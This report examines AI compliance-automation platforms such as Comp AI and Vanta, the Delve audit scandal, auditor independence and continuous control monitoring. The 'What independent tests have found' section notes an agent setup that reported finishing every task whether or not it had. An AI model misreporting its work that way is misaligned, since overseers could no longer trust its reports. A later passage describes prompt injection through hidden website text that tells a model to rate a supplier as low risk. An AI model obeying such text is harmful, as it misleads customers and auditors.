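Comp AI claimed in 2025 that its AI could handle up to 90% of the compliance process, but did not say what the percentage measured. If the AI saved 90% of the 40 to 80 staff hours that Pierce estimates for a first examination, 4 to 8 hours of work would remain. That seems too little time to read every policy, choose what to monitor, try out the tests, decide who should keep access and fix whatever fails.

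The claim is more plausible as a share of tasks. Suppose an audit involves 100 tasks, of which 90 take ten minutes each by hand and 10 take three hours each. The short tasks take 15 hours in total and the long ones take 30. Software that does all the short tasks would automate 90% of the list but save a third of the time. The long tasks are probably the ones that need judgement, such as deciding how to handle a risk or changing how engineers release code.

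Similarly, setting up Sprinto still took WarpBuild days of engineering time. Browser agents and plain-language tests should reduce the number of manual screenshots, which were a real part of the work. Comp AI has not published before-and-after figures for staff hours, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

Comp AI's comparison with Sprinto also overstates the gain in speed. Comp AI says its customers take about 14 days on average to become audit-ready for a SOC 2 Type II, compared with six months for Sprinto. WarpBuild put its controls in place with Sprinto in 45 days. Its six months also included the observation period and the audit, which Comp AI customers need too. On that one example, the fair comparison is 14 days against 45, which would still be a large difference if Comp AI's average holds up.

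### Vanta's agent

Vanta announced its own AI agent in June 2025. VentureBeat described it as working without human intervention, but in the same article Vanta's chief product officer, Jeremy Epling, said that people approve every recommended change before it takes effect.

Vanta's agent read a customer's existing policies, matched them to controls and gave reasons for each match. It checked uploaded evidence against the audit's requirements before the auditor saw it. It also looked for conflicts between policies and practice. In Epling's example, the agent flags a policy that promises a response within five days when the customer's automated test allows ten. A model-written policy can introduce this kind of error, and Comp AI's documentation doesn't describe an equivalent check. Comp AI's models draft policies, a feature Vanta promised for later.

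The evidence that the agent saves time comes from one customer. SiliconANGLE's *Vanta launches AI Agent to automate compliance workflows* (2025) quotes Anne Simpson, who runs security and compliance at Databook, as saying the agent saves 12 hours a week. Vanta's own survey found that companies spend up to 21 hours a week on compliance, so Databook would be saving more than half of that maximum. A customer quoted at a product launch is unlikely to be typical.

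Comp AI argues that a platform built around agents differs from older software with agents added. Its *Replace Legacy GRC with AI* supports this by comparing agents with manual evidence collection, spreadsheets and expensive consultants, much of which Vanta and Drata had already replaced before Comp AI existed.

Comp AI's history doesn't fit the argument well either. Its first release was much like the older platforms, and it added agents later, as Vanta did. Both companies check branch protection the same way. Vanta's *GitHub integration guide* describes reading the settings directly from GitHub and also tracking whether engineers reviewed changes before release. Comp AI's browser agent and plain-language tests are useful, but competitors can add them too. Comp AI hasn't published error rates or staff hours that would show whether building around agents gives better results.

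### What independent tests have found

Comp AI has published no accuracy figures for its policies, supplier ratings, questionnaire answers or browser verdicts. Studies of other systems doing similar work give a rough idea of the errors to expect.

*ReCon* (2026) tested eight small language models, suited to modest hardware, as auditors of 93 controls from ISO/IEC 27002, the guidance that accompanies ISO 27001. Each model judged whether policy evidence conformed. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on conforming and non-conforming cases, so guessing scores 50%. The best model reached 75.0% and the worst 52.4%, and four of the eight scored below 60%. Comp AI uses larger models, which should do better, but nobody has reported by how much.

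*PROBE* (2026) tested a model's judgments of whether AI agents had broken policies against an agreed human label in 207 cases. People found violations in 42 cases. The model caught 38 of them, but it also flagged 121 of the 165 cases in which people found no violation. A compliance platform with that judge would miss few problems but raise many false alarms, and users might soon stop reading the alerts.

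*Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study with the accounting firm PwC Germany, checked financial reports against accounting rules. The researchers were not confident that off-the-shelf models could do this reliably, but they tested models as old as Llama 2, so their result is a poor guide to current models.

Browser agents have done badly on unfamiliar websites. In *WebRetriever* (2026), human reviewers judged that agents succeeded at basic navigation in 21.1% of tasks on average, and in 11.8% on a harder version where they also had to extract information from the right page. The benchmark has 1,550 tasks on 800 websites, according to *WebFovea* (2026). Agents have struggled even more with longer work, such as the tasks in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which required them to research a subject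 and build documents, spreadsheets and slides. Even agents using strong models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fully succeeded at almost none of these tasks.

Comp AI's agent has an easier task because it visits the same page each time, often starting at that page's URL, after a person has watched it succeed once. Its success rate is probably far above 21%, and newer models should raise it further.

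How many tasks an agent completes also depends on how it reads a page. *WebPageBench* (2026) tested the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 152 tasks. It completed 74% to 76% when it could read the page's underlying structure and 48% when it worked from screenshots. One agent setup in the study reported that it had finished every task, whether or not it had, so an agent's own report of success is weak evidence.

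Another question is who checks the agent's work. *OpenComputer* (2026), *SCALECUA* (2026) and *StructAgent* (2026) compared automatic verdicts on computer tasks with human ones.

| Study | What gave the verdict | Cases | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenComputer* | A model looking at screenshots | 120 | 79% |
| *OpenComputer* | Fixed code reading the program's actual state | 120 | 94% |
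| *SCALECUA* | Checking programs for automatically generated tasks | 160 | 82.5% |
| *StructAgent* | A model given screenshots and a list of actions | 150 | 86% |

The two *OpenComputer* rows come closest to the choice a Comp AI customer faces between a browser screenshot judged by a model and a coded check through an integration. On the same 120 tasks, the model disagreed with people 25 times, while the code disagreed with them 7 times. A company should therefore use the integration where one exists and the browser agent for everything else. *SCALECUA*'s lower figure shows that a coded check is only as good as the person or model that wrote it, which matters for tests that an agent builds from a sentence.

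For an audit, a false pass is worse than a false failure, because people investigate failures. *StructAgent*'s judge wrongly passed 7 of the 150 cases and wrongly failed 14. *AgentSynth* (2025) tested for false passes by altering successful results so that they narrowly missed the goal, for example by saving a file under an almost correct name. The model accepted 12% of these near misses. A screenshot of the wrong two-factor page is a similar near miss.

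Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 agent runs that human reviewers had labelled successful and judged 8 to be failures. In one of them, the agent was asked to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. A busy founder approving a trial run could easily miss a similar error.

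Vanta has at least published a test of AI on related work. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), its researchers had three of Anthropic's Claude models write software for four uses and scored it against SOC 2 criteria. They released all 24 outputs, the scoring rules and the predictions they made beforehand. The study doesn't test Vanta's own agent, but Comp AI could publish its agents' verdicts in the same way.

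### What the agents can reach

To collect evidence, a compliance platform needs access to the customer's cloud accounts, code, staff directory and laptops. An attacker who broke into the platform could try to use all those connections. The usual protection is to give each connection only the access it needs, preferably read-only. Cloudflare's security scanner for GitHub, for instance, has read-only access to an organisation's settings.

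Comp AI offers two ways to connect GitHub. The newer one, which it recommends, has read-only access to the repositories the customer selects. The original also requires write access, because GitHub has no read-only option for private repositories under that type of login. Both run the same checks, so write access adds risk without providing more evidence. Comp AI doesn't require customers who connected the old way to switch, and it keeps write access until they do.

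The browser agent is harder to restrict because it signs in as a user and can do whatever that user can. For unattended runs, it also needs the setup key that generates two-factor codes. Two-factor authentication normally forces a thief to get both the password and a separate device, but Comp AI's vault holds both the password and the key, so someone who gets into the vault needs nothing else. Comp AI encrypts both and advises customers to create a dedicated account and authenticator for the agent, which they can revoke separately. That limits the damage, but the dedicated account still needs administrator powers if the agent has to open settings pages that only administrators can see.

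Agents also face prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions that somebody has hidden in a document or web page. CodeDocs Vault found no specific defence against this in Comp AI's code and noted that uploaded documents go straight into the model's instructions. A supplier could also hide text on its own website instructing the model to rate it as low risk. If the model can only read and write reports, the result is a wrong rating, but the possible harm grows with every action the software lets the model take.

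Comp AI does let a model prepare one kind of action with serious consequences. When a cloud scan finds a problem, such as a storage folder open to the public, Claude Opus 4.6 drafts commands to fix it. The software reads the current settings, has the model revise the plan, asks the user to acknowledge it and then runs the commands, with steps ready to undo them. A wrong access rule could take the hospital's appointment service offline. Running the commands also requires permission to change live systems, which a customer that only wants audit evidence has no reason to grant.

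Comp AI customers can widen access further by letting ChatGPT, Claude Desktop and similar assistants operate their compliance programme through an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer. Anyone who copies that key from an employee's laptop may be able to operate the programme too.

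## Who signs the audit report, and the Delve case

Comp AI can prepare almost everything the hospital's supplier needs for a SOC 2 examination, but an independent accounting firm has to sign the report. Comp AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) offer a "compliance automation platform", which is software for the customer's side of the work.

A platform can draft all of the company's parts of the report, such as the system description and the list of controls, but the tests, their results and the opinion must come from the auditor. If the platform writes those too, the report is only the company's own account, even though an accountant signed it.

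This matters even when everybody is honest. Comp AI's check still passed when the supplier selected only one of its twelve repositories. An auditor who gets the full list from GitHub can find the eleven that were left out, but one who signs a conclusion the platform generated will repeat the error.

### Who pays the auditor

The hospital relies on the report, but the supplier pays for it, so the auditor's income comes from the company it examines. Financial audits have the same problem, though an auditor with many clients can afford to lose one. A compliance platform weakens that protection because it may influence which auditor hundreds of clients choose.

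| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays the auditor | What the auditor may lose by finding fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate purchase | The customer | The customer | One customer |
| Referral | The customer, from the platform's suggestions | The customer | One customer and future referrals |
| Bundle | Usually the platform | The platform, out of the package price | All the work the platform sends |

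Suppose an accounting firm does 200 examinations a year at $4,000 each, and 180 of them come from one platform. If a qualified opinion annoys a customer, the firm could lose $4,000, but if it annoys the platform, the firm could lose $720,000 of its $800,000 in fees.

A bundle also gives the platform a reason to look for a cheap audit. If the customer pays $10,000 for the package, the platform keeps every dollar it saves on the auditor's fee. The bundle is also convenient for the customer, since a founder who has never met an auditor doesn't have to find one and gets a single bill.

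### The accountants' warnings

The AICPA warned its members about these arrangements for much of 2026. In February its magazine, Journal of Accountancy, reported that dozens of vendors were selling SOC 2 tools, some promising results in weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms, so some have built networks of accounting firms to do the examinations. The firms are often small and sometimes have operations overseas. In their marketing, the vendors with these networks allude to thousands of reports a year.

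At that volume, examiners may have little time for each report. If ten examiners produced 2,000 reports a year, each report would get about a day and a quarter of one person's time. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said one result is reports that are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, complained that vendors were trying to dictate how auditors work without understanding the standards auditors must follow.

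The accountants in the article all work for firms that compete with the high-volume ones, so they have a commercial reason to describe cheap reports as bad. Linton acknowledged "intense fee pressures". But anyone with access to several of a firm's reports can easily check O'Brien's complaint by comparing them.

In April, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* compared the contracts between auditors and platforms with the profession's code of conduct. The auditor must set the examination fee. If a platform sells a package that includes the examination, and effectively controls the fee or ties it to other services, the auditor's independence may suffer. An auditor who knows a tool well may charge less because the work goes faster, but must not use the platform's other services to justify the price.

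Referrals can create a similar dependence, even without a commission, when one platform supplies a large share of an auditor's clients or has an exclusive relationship with the firm. If a payment between the two counts as a referral fee, the auditor may have to disclose it to the client in writing. A contract that requires the auditor to finish within a fixed number of days is also a concern, because it prevents the auditor from extending the work when a particular client needs more testing.

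Some contracts interfere with the examination more directly. One might entitle the platform to observe the audit work or sit in on the auditor's conversations with the client. Another might make the auditor pay the platform for access to evidence, or include a non-disparagement clause that stops the auditor from telling the client about a problem with the platform. An auditor who found the eleven unmonitored repositories would need to tell the supplier that the platform's list was incomplete, and a badly written clause could discourage that.

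The code also covers advertising. Auditors may not guarantee a clean result or a "100% pass rate", or let a vendor make that promise for them. These rules don't ban bundles or referrals, but an auditor has to judge how serious each threat is, put safeguards in place, and turn the work down if the safeguards aren't enough.

In May the AICPA turned to enforcement through peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect a sample of its work. According to *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* in the Journal of Accountancy, one SOC 2 engagement is often too small a sample, because a copied report may look sensible until a reviewer compares it with another. When the risk seems high, for example because the firm's timelines look unreasonable, reviewers may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners. They compare the reports with one another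 and with the previous year's.

If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the auditor didn't adapt them to each client, the reviewer will probably class the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning they fall short of professional standards. The firm may then get a deficiency in its peer review report and have to change its procedures or let an outsider review finished work.

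Five reports are enough to catch a firm that copies everything, but would often miss one that copies selectively. If a firm used the same text for half its clients, a random five reports would include at least two with that text about 81% of the time. If it used the same text for a fifth of its clients, the chance would drop to about 26%.

AICPA staff planned, from 1 June, to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. The new procedure follows the existing review schedule, so a firm whose review had just finished might not face it for some time. The AICPA was also considering a quality centre for SOC work, and firms that joined could use their membership as a badge.

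The concern continued into August, when RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compared the market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. Andersen had earned large consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. A SOC 2 auditor bundled with a compliance platform has a somewhat different conflict, because its valuable client is the platform rather than the company it audits.

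### The platforms' reply

Vendors answer that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, which helps both the companies that need reports and the customers who read them. The accountants accept much of this. Linton credited the tools with showing auditors how to use modern technology, and KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) acknowledges that automation may make SOC 2 more affordable for smaller businesses. Without these tools, a company as small as WarpBuild might not have gotten a report, and its customers would have known less about its security.

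A compliance platform mostly saves time on collecting evidence, and somebody still has to judge the evidence. Suppose an auditor needs 60 hours for a small examination and spends 25 of them collecting screenshots. A good platform might cut the job to 40 hours. If the auditor finishes in five hours, they must have cut back on testing too.

KPMG uses branch protection as an example. A checklist auditor confirms that the rules are switched on, while a more thorough one asks how the company knows they stayed on throughout the audit period, since somebody could have switched them off. KPMG sells audits, so it benefits if buyers prefer the thorough auditor, but the question is easy to ask.

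### The leak at Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. Much like Comp AI, they promised compliance in days through AI. Insight Partners led their $32 million round in July 2025. In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed several hundred Delve customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports was open to the public, and claimed that the reports were fraudulent.

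An anonymous account published a long article about the leaked files on 18 March 2026, according to *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps* (Curry, 2026). The writer, DeepDelver (2026), claims in the article, *Delve*, to work for one of the customers that received the December email and to have investigated with people at others. The central accusation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and that accounting firms signed them without doing the work.

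Both sides agree that the spreadsheet was real. In an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik acknowledged that a document with links to draft audit reports had become public through "human error". He also assured them that this did not affect the validity of their reports.

### What the leaked reports have in common

DeepDelver counted 575 leaked files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports (259 of them Type II) and 81 were ISO 27001 forms. The same sentence about security software on laptops appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports.

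That number is among the weaker parts of the evidence, though it was widely repeated. The sentence comes from the system description, which the audited company is supposed to provide and which platforms commonly draft from templates. Two reports can also share a sentence without being identical. Comp AI's *Looking for a Delve alternative?* alleges "identical boilerplate reports across 493 of 494 clients", which is more than the search showed.

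According to DeepDelver, the sections that an auditor should have written contained the same tests with the same results in all 259 Type II reports. In every one, the auditor supposedly could not test how the company handled security incidents because none had occurred. Supposedly, no company had made a significant change in its key people or lost a customer either. One conclusion was missing the same verb each time. The result for the control on cybersecurity insurance repeated that there had been no incidents instead of addressing insurance.

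Each of these results is believable for one small company over three months. But if each Delve customer had a 95% chance of making no significant change in key people during its audit period, independently of the others, the chance that all 259 made none would be about one in 590,000. At 99%, the chance would still be only about 7%, without counting the lost customers. Real tests would almost certainly have produced some variation.

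Other files suggest that the conclusions were written first. Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion and test results while the spaces for the company's description and signature were blank. Spreadsheet rows filled with meaningless text such as "sdf" had produced reports for a company called "sdf", including an auditor's section. One draft had the cover of one accounting firm and the licence number of another.

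These were drafts, which an auditor could have rewritten after doing the tests. DeepDelver anticipated this defence and compared drafts with final reports. For the two customers shown in the article, Ziina and Cluely, the only difference was the auditor's digital signature, and DeepDelver says the same is true of the rest. If so, the auditors signed text that Delve had prepared. The comparison doesn't show what they looked at before signing, but an auditor who had read the insurance result would presumably have corrected it.

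By contrast, Prescient Assurance audited the software company Lovable, also a Delve customer, and DeepDelver found that the tests and conclusions in that report were specific to Lovable. The system description still had Delve's standard text, including claims that Prescient had not tested. So Delve customers could get a real examination or, if DeepDelver is right, hardly any, depending on who signed the report.

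DeepDelver also collected 322 public trust pages from Delve customers whose only framework was SOC 2, and found the same 51 controls on 321 of them. A platform may reasonably start every customer with the same list, but if the article is accurate, customers could publish the page before doing any work and it would show the controls as complete. DeepDelver's company advertised a penetration test on its page although it had only run an automated scan.

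### The accounts that are harder to check

Other accusations depend on screenshots and the word of an anonymous customer. DeepDelver says Delve supplied ready-made minutes for board meetings that never happened, and marked training, background checks and laptop security as complete for employees who had done none of them. If true, these accusations would be more serious than copied wording because they involve false evidence, which could mislead even an honest auditor.

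DeepDelver's company spent about 4 hours, plus 2 hours per employee, on Delve's process, and more than 200 hours doing the work properly afterwards. The shorter time isn't suspicious by itself, because for a 20-person company it would come to 44 hours, which is within Pierce's estimate for an ordinary first examination.

The price is harder to explain. DeepDelver says Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then settled for $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the two audits or the software. DeepDelver also reports that a certification firm in Delve's network offered both audits together for less than $2,000.

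### Delve's answer

Delve replied with an apology and a counter-accusation. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. He also claimed that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it for a smear campaign. The Tech (2026) reports that the founders insisted in a video on 3 April that the accuser was not a whistleblower.

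| Subject | DeepDelver's accusation | Delve's position |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' conclusions | Delve wrote them before an auditor saw any evidence | It provides templates and leaves the audit to independent firms |
| Board minutes and risk assessments | Customers adopted fake records | The templates are only starting points |
| Automation | Only 14 integrations connect to another system | The product has more than 600 automated tests |
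| The leaked files | Delve left them open to the public | Human error in December's account, a targeted attack in the later one |

Delve's two explanations of the leak can both be true, since somebody may have deliberately copied a file that Delve had carelessly left open. Neither explanation casts doubt on the contents, because stolen documents can be genuine. Kaushik describes the posts as a mixture of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, but his statement does not address the 259 identical sets of test results.

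He announced that Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and stopping "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". Delve also promised customers direct contact with their auditors. These steps imply that some of its auditors had been inadequate and that its software had been involved in the audit process in some way, but they fall well short of an admission that Delve wrote the audit conclusions.

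The accuser published more alleged evidence soon after the denial, according to TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about ‘fake compliance’*. Accorp, the firm named on most of the leaked SOC 2 reports, has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, the blog Development Corporate reports. That denial is hard to reconcile with a leaked spreadsheet that DeepDelver says was titled "Ongoing Accorp audits", although "affiliation" could mean only a formal partnership.

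A separate dispute, which has no bearing on whether the audits were real, concerns a workflow tool that Delve sold to larger customers. DeepDelver accused Delve of passing off the open-source product of another start-up, Sim.ai, as its own. StrictlyVC reported that Sim.ai's chief executive, Emir Karabeg, confirmed telling DeepDelver that Delve had no licence agreement with Sim.ai. Kaushik replied that the code's Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and that Delve had substantially rebuilt the code. The licence does allow this without a separate agreement, as long as the seller keeps the required notices, so the disagreement is about attribution.

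### Investors, customers and where Delve stands

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had taken Delve in 2024, gave the clearest public response of any backer. According to Hills in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*, its chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Kocalar called it "parting ways". Y Combinator's decision carries some weight because it could see more of the company than outsiders can, but Tan published no findings about the audits.

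Sherry reported in *The Delve Scandal* that technology companies were also distancing themselves from Delve. They had good reason to act before anyone had proved the allegations. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on the companies that relied on flawed certifications. If the hospital's supplier had sent out such a report, the supplier would have made a false statement about its own security, even if it believed the report was true.

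Delve offered free re-audits and penetration tests to all active customers. A new auditor can re-examine logs that still exist, but can't recreate an access review that nobody performed. A customer missing such a review would need a new observation period and wait months for a replacement report. Delve does not appear to have published how many re-audits it completed or what they found.

Two security incidents have since drawn attention to Delve's work. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled certifications for Context AI, which had disclosed an incident the week before. Delve is also a defendant in one of the lawsuits over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI, according to a Business Insider report reproduced by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. Delve was named because it had certified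 another defendant, the software company Berrie AI. Neither incident shows that an audit report was false, since companies with careful audits suffer breaches too.

No court or accountancy board appears to have ruled on the central accusation. The established facts are that a spreadsheet linking to draft reports leaked, Delve changed its audit arrangements, and Y Combinator removed Delve. The allegation that auditors' conclusions were copied has strong documentary support, since DeepDelver published the files and others can repeat the searches. There is much less public evidence that employee records were fabricated or that the founders knew what was happening.

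### Comp AI's promises

Comp AI used the scandal to look for customers. On its page for people leaving Delve, the company promises "unique reports" that are "never templated" and guarantees full auditor independence. A platform can't properly guarantee either, because the auditor writes the report and has to protect its own independence.

The page's figures for Delve also appear to come from a template. Comp AI lists Delve's price as $20,000 to $80,000 a year, with the audit and penetration test as extras. Comp AI's *Compliance that helps you close deals* gives exactly the same figures for Sprinto, including the average times for each framework. DeepDelver's company paid Delve $6,000 with everything included. A careless sales page is weak evidence about the audits, but it isn't a reliable comparison for buyers.

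In a postscript, DeepDelver claims that Comp AI operates in a very similar way to Delve, but does not support this with the kind of documents it published about Delve. Comp AI links to the post but does not appear to have replied to the claim.

Comp AI gives different figures for how long it takes to prepare for an audit. *Compliance made effortless with AI* advertised "Audit ready in 24 hours" for a SOC 2 Type I report, while the company's comparison with Sprinto gives an average of about 10 days. Jay Singh, chief executive of Casper Studios, says in a testimonial that his company was audit-ready in 2 days and received its Type I report 7 days later.

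Nine days breaks no rule for a Type I report, but it leaves the auditor only one week to understand the company, assess the design and write the report. That might be enough for a very small company with one product. The AICPA now wants peer reviewers to question timelines like this.

In a sales proposal hosted by the review site G2, Comp AI schedules the start of the "audit period" after 2 weeks and "You're compliant!" after 12. If this is a Type II examination, observation and reporting have to fit into 10 weeks. Pierce allows 4 to 8 weeks for the auditor's remaining work after the period ends, which would leave 2 to 6 weeks of observation, well below the usual minimum of three months. The schedule would make more sense for a Type I report, or if "compliant" means something other than a finished audit.

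The same proposal offers a trust portal within 24 hours. Comp AI says these pages show only verified controls, so a new customer's page should be nearly empty on its first day. Prospective customers could easily check this during a trial, and what DeepDelver found on Delve's pages makes it a good test.

### Who chooses Comp AI's auditors, and at what price

Comp AI says customers may bring any accredited auditor. It also advertises a "fixed-fee auditor included", and under the sales proposal it manages the process with outside audit firms and includes their costs in the package. Customers can choose, but the easiest option is the kind of bundle the April article warns about.

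Bundling is a risk factor, but it doesn't show that an audit was bad. A competent firm could set its own fee and do a thorough job, with Comp AI passing the cost on. Comp AI does not appear to publish the names of the firms in its bundle, what it pays them or who decides the amount. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether the auditor set its own fee or the platform set a low price and found an auditor willing to accept it.

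The advertised prices make the question more pressing. Comp AI's *SOC 2 Audit-Ready in Hours, Not Months. Guaranteed or It's Free* lists a starting price of $3,000, including the audit and penetration test. Elsewhere, Comp AI estimates that a company buying each piece separately would pay $12,000 to $25,000 for an independent audit and $10,000 to $20,000 for a penetration test. Together, the two would cost at least $22,000, about seven times the package's starting price.

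The low price may have an innocent explanation. It may apply only to the smallest job, the estimates may be too high because high estimates make the package look cheap, or Comp AI may be using investors' money to win customers. It is also possible that the auditor and the testers do less work. Comp AI now quotes each customer individually, based on frameworks, company size and timeline, so $3,000 may not be typical.

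Comp AI's guarantee is a more direct problem, because the company has advertised a "100% audit pass rate" and a refund for customers who don't pass. The April article gives "100% pass rate" as an example of a promise that the code of conduct may prohibit. The code binds accountants, not Comp AI, but an auditor who takes work from the bundle is responsible for promotion tied to its services. Linton warned in February that an accountant can be liable for a third party's false claims, but only if the firm has endorsed them in some way.

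Offering a refund also gives Comp AI a financial interest in the auditor's opinion. If the auditor of the hospital's supplier gives a qualified opinion, Comp AI may have to return the money, and Comp AI also sends that auditor new clients. The pass rate is a poor sign of quality anyway, because most SOC 2 reports carry a clean opinion. According to DeepDelver, Delve's salespeople also said that none of their customers had failed an audit.

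An auditor must be independent of the compliance platform as well as the customer if the platform counts as a "responsible party" for the controls under examination. That depends on the platform's services and the scope of the examination. Comp AI can repair laptop settings and run fixes in a customer's cloud account, which is closer to operating controls than to just reading them. An auditor with a commercial relationship with Comp AI would have to consider whether it is a responsible party before accepting the work.

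The hospital's supplier can avoid most of these problems by choosing its own auditor and paying that auditor directly. Before signing with Comp AI, it should ask how much the price falls if it arranges the audit itself. If it takes the bundle, it can still ask for the auditor's name and latest peer review results, who set the fee, and whether the auditor will get lists of staff and code repositories directly from the systems that hold them. An auditor who never speaks to anyone at the supplier would be a bad sign.

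### What open code can show

Comp AI presents its open code as the answer to Delve, whose product was closed. Any programmer can read how the checks work and search the code for text that an auditor should write, such as ready-made test results. Anyone who found some could publish the exact lines.

Finding no report generator in Comp AI's code would be less informative, because Delve's alleged generator seems to have run from a Google spreadsheet that filled in Google documents, separate from the product customers used. Even if Delve had published all of its product code, the spreadsheet might not have been visible. Comp AI's code repository also doesn't include its contracts with auditors or its emails to them.

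It's also impossible to tell from the code whether an auditor did the work, because the auditor's choice of samples, notes and doubts about evidence are in the audit firm's working papers. Even if Comp AI stored perfectly accurate evidence for a year, an auditor could sign the report without opening it. A careful auditor could also discover that some of the evidence was wrong and report the exceptions.

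The finished reports would be better evidence, but SOC 2 reports are confidential, and most outsiders never see more than one or two. A large hospital group might hold reports from several suppliers that use Comp AI. Its security staff could compare the auditors' tests, sample sizes and results, as the AICPA's peer reviewers now do. The staff could also check whether an auditor used a single example as evidence that a control worked for months. KPMG gives the example of a security alert. Inspecting one alert shows that the system produces alerts, but not that anybody dealt with them during the rest of the period.

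## Checking controls all year instead of once

A SOC 2 report can be accurate on the day the hospital receives it and out of date soon after. Dina reports Carhart's example of a company that passes its audit and, two weeks later, deploys an AI agent that can access customer data or change permissions. Carhart said this doesn't invalidate the audit, but "it simply wasn't designed to tell you in real time what changed afterward".

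If the hospital's supplier ends one audit period on 31 August and starts a 12-month period the next day, an agent that goes live on 14 September falls in the new period. The hospital would wait more than a year for the report on that period, and the auditor might not have included the agent's launch in the sample of changes.

The SOC 2 criteria date from 2017 and contain no rule specific to AI agents, but the general rules on access, software changes and suppliers still apply. The supplier has to authorise the agent's access and limit it to what the job needs. Its controls may or may not catch an agent that somebody set up without permission, because each company designs its own controls. For example, if the quarterly access review starts from the staff list in the personnel system, an agent that logs in with an API key won't be on that list.

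Continuous monitoring can have the same gap. Neither Comp AI's GitHub check nor its laptop check would detect a new agent with access to the patient database. A cloud scan might, if the agent's permissions were unusually broad. To be sure of catching it, someone would have to add a check that lists every account and key that can reach the database and compares them with an approved list.

Better evidence that controls need watching comes from the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), for which the research company Ipsos interviewed the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities more than once. It asked about five basic technical controls, including firewalls and prompt software updates. Of the organisations that had all five at their first interview, 23% no longer did at their second, while 42% of those that didn't have all five had gained them. The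 organisations reported this themselves, and some of the change may only mean that a different person took the call. Even so, controls seem to lapse often enough that a yearly check would leave many broken for months.

### What frequent checks gain

Suppose a control fails at a random moment and the next check always finds the failure. If checks are a time T apart, the failure goes undetected for T/2 on average. That is about 183 days for yearly checks, 12 hours for daily ones and 30 minutes for hourly ones.

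Nearly all the gain comes from moving to daily checks. Switching from daily to hourly checks saves another 11.5 hours, which matters little if the supplier takes five days to repair the fault. Vanta, Drata and similar platforms already read settings automatically, so most of this gain was available before Comp AI existed. Comp AI says the older software leaves companies with "periodic snapshots" because people still do much of the work. That criticism is fair for a quarterly access review, but much less so for a setting that software reads every day.

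Real checks sometimes miss a failure. If each check independently catches it with probability p, it takes 1/p checks on average. The first comes after T/2 and each further one adds T, so the average delay is

T/2 + (1/p − 1)T = T(1/p − 1/2).

For daily checks with p = 0.8, that is 24 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 18 hours.

| Time between checks | Every check catches the failure | 80% chance per check | 50% chance per check |
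|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 90 minutes |
| A day | 12 hours | 18 hours | 36 hours |
| Three months | 46 days | 68 days | 137 days |
| A year | 183 days | 274 days | 548 days |

By this formula, a daily check that misses half the time still beats a perfect quarterly review by a factor of 30. But the formula only works if misses are random, as when a page fails to load, so that the next check may succeed. A badly designed check misses the same things every time. The branch protection check that looks at one repository out of twelve, for example, will overlook the other eleven every day.

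If the supplier's daily checks find 80% of failures at the first attempt and can never detect the other 20%, the undetected failures wait for the yearly audit. The average delay is then about 37 days instead of 18 hours, assuming the auditor finds everything. Running the same checks every hour would save less than half a day, while extending them to cover 90% of failures would cut the average to about 19 days. A company with limited time should therefore add missing repositories, laptops and accounts before it pays for more frequent checks. Monitoring does not help with a control that has no check at all, such as a manager's judgement about who needs access to patient records.

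Frequent checks can also miss short failures. If an engineer switches off branch protection for ten minutes, releases a change and switches it back on, a daily check has a 0.7% chance of running in that window, and an hourly check has a 17% chance. A log of every change to the branch protection rules would include even a brief lapse, but a person or program would have to read the log to notice it.

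### False alarms and the people who answer them

If the supplier runs 100 checks once a day and each has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a failure, it will get about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. Running the same checks hourly would produce about 24 a day.

Real failures are probably much rarer. If the five controls in the UK survey lapsed independently, a 23% loss would mean that about 5% of organisations lost any particular one. Assuming the interviews were a year apart, 100 controls would then produce about five lasting failures a year, and only one alert in 74 would be real. The true share should be higher, because the survey doesn't count faults repaired between interviews, or a single unencrypted laptop. But whoever reads the alerts would soon learn that most need no action, and might skip a real one.

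Code that reads a setting should be wrong far less than 1% of the time, but models that judge screenshots make more mistakes. The judge in *StructAgent* wrongly failed 14 of 150 cases. At that rate, ten daily browser checks would produce about one false alarm a day.

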